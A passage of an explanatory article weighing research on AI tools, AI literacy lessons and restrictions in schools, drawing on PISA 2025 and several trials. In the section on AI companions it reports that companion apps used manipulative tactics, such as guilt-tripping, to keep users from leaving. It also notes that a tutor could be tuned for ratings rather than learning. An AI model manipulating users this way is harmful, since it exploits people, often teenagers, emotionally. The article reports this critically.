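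It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. In one of the longer follow-ups, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, but they had spent 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the other group, and that may explain the difference.

### Do lessons about AI change how students use it?

The Stanford reviewers studied AI tools rather than lessons about AI. PISA is slightly more relevant to such lessons because the OECD asked students whether they had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in class. About six in ten said yes, ranging from 31% to more than 80% across countries.

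Andreas Schleicher, the head of PISA, says in the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) that AI literacy can help students use AI more effectively. The PISA data offer only weak support for this. Among students who had AI literacy lessons, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn did slightly better in science than those who used it less or not at all. But according to a footnote in the OECD chapter, students who had assessed AI-generated content in class did no better in science, on average, than those who had not, once their own and their schools' backgrounds were taken into account. Students who had assessed online information in general did better.

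A science test is a poor measure of these lessons, because a lesson on checking chatbots could succeed without teaching students any science. A better measure would be whether students accept fewer wrong answers from chatbots afterwards.

Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu tested whether teaching AI literacy helps in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They gave some final-year high school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, while a control group didn't get the text. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

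The students followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text made no significant difference to this. But students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. They had become more suspicious but no better at judging the suggestions, like the student in the bridge example who rejects a text "because AI makes mistakes".

This result doesn't show that a course would fail, because a short text is a weak form of teaching. An older trial gives some reason for optimism. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues studied 499 high school students in an American school district. Some had six 50-minute lessons on leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. These students improved more than students in comparable classes at judging whether online sources were credible.

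The six lessons were about websites, and the researchers tested students on set tasks, not on what they did at home. Still, practice may help explain why the results differed from those of the Estonian trial. The American students practised a specific habit for five hours in total, while the Estonian students read about a problem. The tasks were also very different, so practice may not be the whole explanation. If it is the main one, the French online courses look too short to change much, and the certificate should require students to practise checking answers.

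In one of the Stanford studies, Anand and Idan had 179 students at an American university, most of them in engineering, study machine learning for three days with ChatGPT or with other resources. ChatGPT helped students more if they were already good at writing prompts and at filtering and verifying the answers, as supporters of AI literacy would predict. But the researchers didn't teach those skills, and students who have them may differ from other students in many ways.

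Simply telling students to be careful seems to do little. In a trial with 42 American undergraduates, students who had to answer a question themselves before consulting AI rated it less credible than students with unrestricted access did. Students who had to verify its answers did not differ significantly from those with unrestricted access. With so few participants, this is weak evidence at best. In a German trial with 241 students in grades 7 to 9, a chatbot that prompted students to use good learning strategies didn't make them use those strategies more, or learn more, than ordinary ChatGPT did.

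The certificate pilot could provide much better evidence. If more schools apply than the Commission can support at first, it could draw lots to decide which start in 2027 and which wait a year. Some months after the first lessons, students in both groups would get the same set of AI answers, some correct and some with planted errors. Examiners would need to count both the wrong answers students accept and the correct ones they reject, because students who distrust everything would do very well if only the first were counted.

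### The case for keeping AI out of schools

The two largest school districts in the United States have chosen to restrict AI. In September 2026, New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

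American students usually finish middle school at about 14, so New York's ban ends just before the age at which the Commission wants to start the certificate. A city could adopt the New York rule and still offer the certificate in its high schools. The Los Angeles moratorium, however, also covers 15-year-olds.

One argument for such bans is that children should learn to read, write and calculate before they have a machine that does it for them. The Turkish mathematics trial and a small Canadian study of 24 programming students support this. In the Canadian study, beginners who got complete solutions from ChatGPT did well on the task but often couldn't explain the code. A student who has never written an essay unaided would also find it hard to judge one written by a chatbot.

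Another argument for restricting AI is that nobody knows what several years of AI use do to a child's learning, and a school can lift a ban later more easily than it can make up for the practice students missed. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, studied AI in education for a year with students, teachers and parents in more than 50 countries. It judged that the risks of generative AI for students currently outweigh the benefits, according to ETUCE's *New Brookings report warns*. But Brookings was judging how students use AI now, and it also thinks well-designed tools can support learning, so its judgement is a reason to change how students use AI at least as much as a reason to ban it.

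The decline in reading makes the argument more urgent. The share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%, according to the OECD. But chatbots weren't widely available for most of that period, so they can't be the only cause, and banning them in schools wouldn't eliminate the problem.

A bigger difficulty is that a school can ban AI only at school. In another of the Stanford studies, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics platform that American students use from grade 5 to university. Some problems consist of text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others rely on graphs, which used to be harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of solving text problems then fell by about 25% relative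 to the graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a student's chance of getting a question right from 70% to about 64%.

This is good evidence that AI can reduce what students learn from practice. But the students were probably doing much of that practice at home, where a school ban wouldn't have stopped them from using AI. Schools would help more by having students do some of the practice in class, without AI, and by giving homework less weight in their marks.

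A ban on student use also leaves teachers free to use AI, which can affect students. In a Turkish trial, 193 teachers of 2,816 students either got an AI assistant for a semester or worked as usual. The students whose teachers had the assistant lost some motivation and confidence, although no one had told them about the assistant. Their average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Most teachers used the assistant to produce materials and revised them very little.

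Schools can still teach about AI where using it is banned. Many of the AILit Framework's activities work offline, so a 12-year-old could do them even under New York's ban.

### What happened when schools restricted phones?

Phone bans give some idea of what restricting AI could achieve. In 2025, nearly half of students in OECD countries attended schools that did not allow phones on the premises, up from 34% in 2022. In schools with phone bans, 27% of students told the OECD that classmates were distracted by digital devices in most or all science lessons, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor rules for particular subjects.

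However, the bans had no clear connection with results. Students in schools with bans scored four points lower in science on average, after accounting for background, and countries where bans spread fastest since 2022 didn't improve more than others. These figures don't show that bans do harm, because schools with problems may be more likely to introduce them. They suggest that a ban can reduce distraction a little, but not enough to raise scores noticeably.

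The Commission's Healthy Screens Pledge is milder, since it would only give families and schools advice. The PISA results are not very encouraging for this kind of advice. Programmes on responsible behaviour online were not clearly linked to less distraction in class, whereas phone bans and rules for particular subjects were.

The pledge is not mainly about distraction in science lessons, and advice might work better at home, where parents can decide to keep phones in the kitchen overnight. Such advice would also support the last of Mînzatu's four aims, knowing when to switch off, which schools can do little about late in the evening. But the parents most likely to read the Commission's advice probably already have such rules.

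### Are AI tutors different from addictive platforms?

The EU favours some restriction, since it plans to legislate on young teenagers' access to social media. Mînzatu's defence of AI in schools, reported by Naharnet, depends on tutoring tools differing from addictive platforms.

This is mostly right for a tool that a school has chosen for its lessons. Singapore's education ministry, for instance, has no reason to want students to stay on its chatbot longer than they need, unlike a social media company that sells advertising.

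A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because a student can ask it both about quadratic equations and about whether her friends dislike her. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents allow it. The non-binding resolution treated companionship as part of the same problem as social media, which shows that many members of the Parliament draw the line in a different place from Mînzatu.

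There is some reason to treat companions that way. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In more than a third of cases, the apps replied with a tactic to keep the person talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. Most American teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had tried an AI companion, so many of them may have met such tactics already.

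The evidence on companionship is not all bad. Walker and colleagues describe two trials with university students:

- In one, 134 students either talked to an AI companion about their social dilemmas every day for two weeks or kept a journal. Those with a companion became more confident in dealing with other people.
- In the other, 486 students either got an AI well-being app for six weeks or continued as usual. The app improved resilience and feelings of belonging, and reduced loneliness, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

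The researchers had young adults use, for short periods, tools meant to support students' well-being. The results may not apply to a 15-year-old using an app that earns more the longer she stays on it.

The same incentives can affect tutoring tools. In the English trial, students preferred the method that taught them least. A company that adjusted its tutor to raise students' ratings could therefore make it more pleasant but less useful, even if nobody intended to make it addictive. Schools can guard against this by choosing tools based on what students can do afterwards without them.

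The boundary between AI and platforms is also becoming less clear for children. EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 20 European countries. Its report highlights the growing presence of generative AI in search, social media and creative apps as well as in educational tools, according to Media & Learning's *New EU Kids Online report on children's use of generative AI*. An age limit for social media would keep younger teenagers from using a social network's chatbot, but not a search engine's.

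### Can schools combine teaching and restriction?

British children's online safety organisations have argued for doing both. In October 2026 they wrote to the prime minister about the planned restrictions on social media (Internet Matters, *Joint letter on children's media literacy*, 2026). They warned of a "cliff edge at 16", when teenagers would suddenly get access to platforms they had never learned to deal with. They also said that children who got round a ban might be less willing to tell an adult about something upsetting, for fear of punishment. But they added that media literacy can't make up for weak regulation, and that children and families shouldn't have to be responsible for online safety.

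The same reasoning applies to AI. If a school kept students away from chatbots until 15 and then lifted the restriction, they would have free access to a powerful tool with no better judgement about how to use it. A certificate at 15 could be a sensible way to end several years of teaching, but it would be a poor substitute for that teaching.

The evidence gives schools good reason to stop students from using AI to produce work that they are supposed to learn from. The case for a complete ban is weaker, because guided use has produced real gains, though not reliably. AI literacy lessons are worth trying, but the Estonian trial suggests that explaining the risks is not enough.

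Taken together, this would allow a gradual approach:

1. Up to about 12, children learn what AI is from games, pictures and printed examples, and do their own work without it.
2. From about 12 to 14, the teacher uses a chatbot in front of the class, and students look for mistakes in its answers.
3. From about 15, students use AI themselves for explanations and feedback, and still regularly write and calculate without it.

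The exact ages are a matter of judgement, because none of the trials described here compared younger and older students to find out when AI starts to do more good than harm. What a student already knows may matter more than her age. A 15-year-old who writes well in her own language could learn a lot from a chatbot's criticism of her essay. But if she is in her first year of Spanish, she might do better to write ten clumsy sentences by herself before asking for help.

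Schools in poorer areas may find the second and third steps hardest. In PISA 2025, disadvantaged students were less likely to have assessed AI-generated information in class. If their schools are also quicker to ban AI because they lack the staff to supervise its use, those students will be barred from using AI at school and taught little about it.
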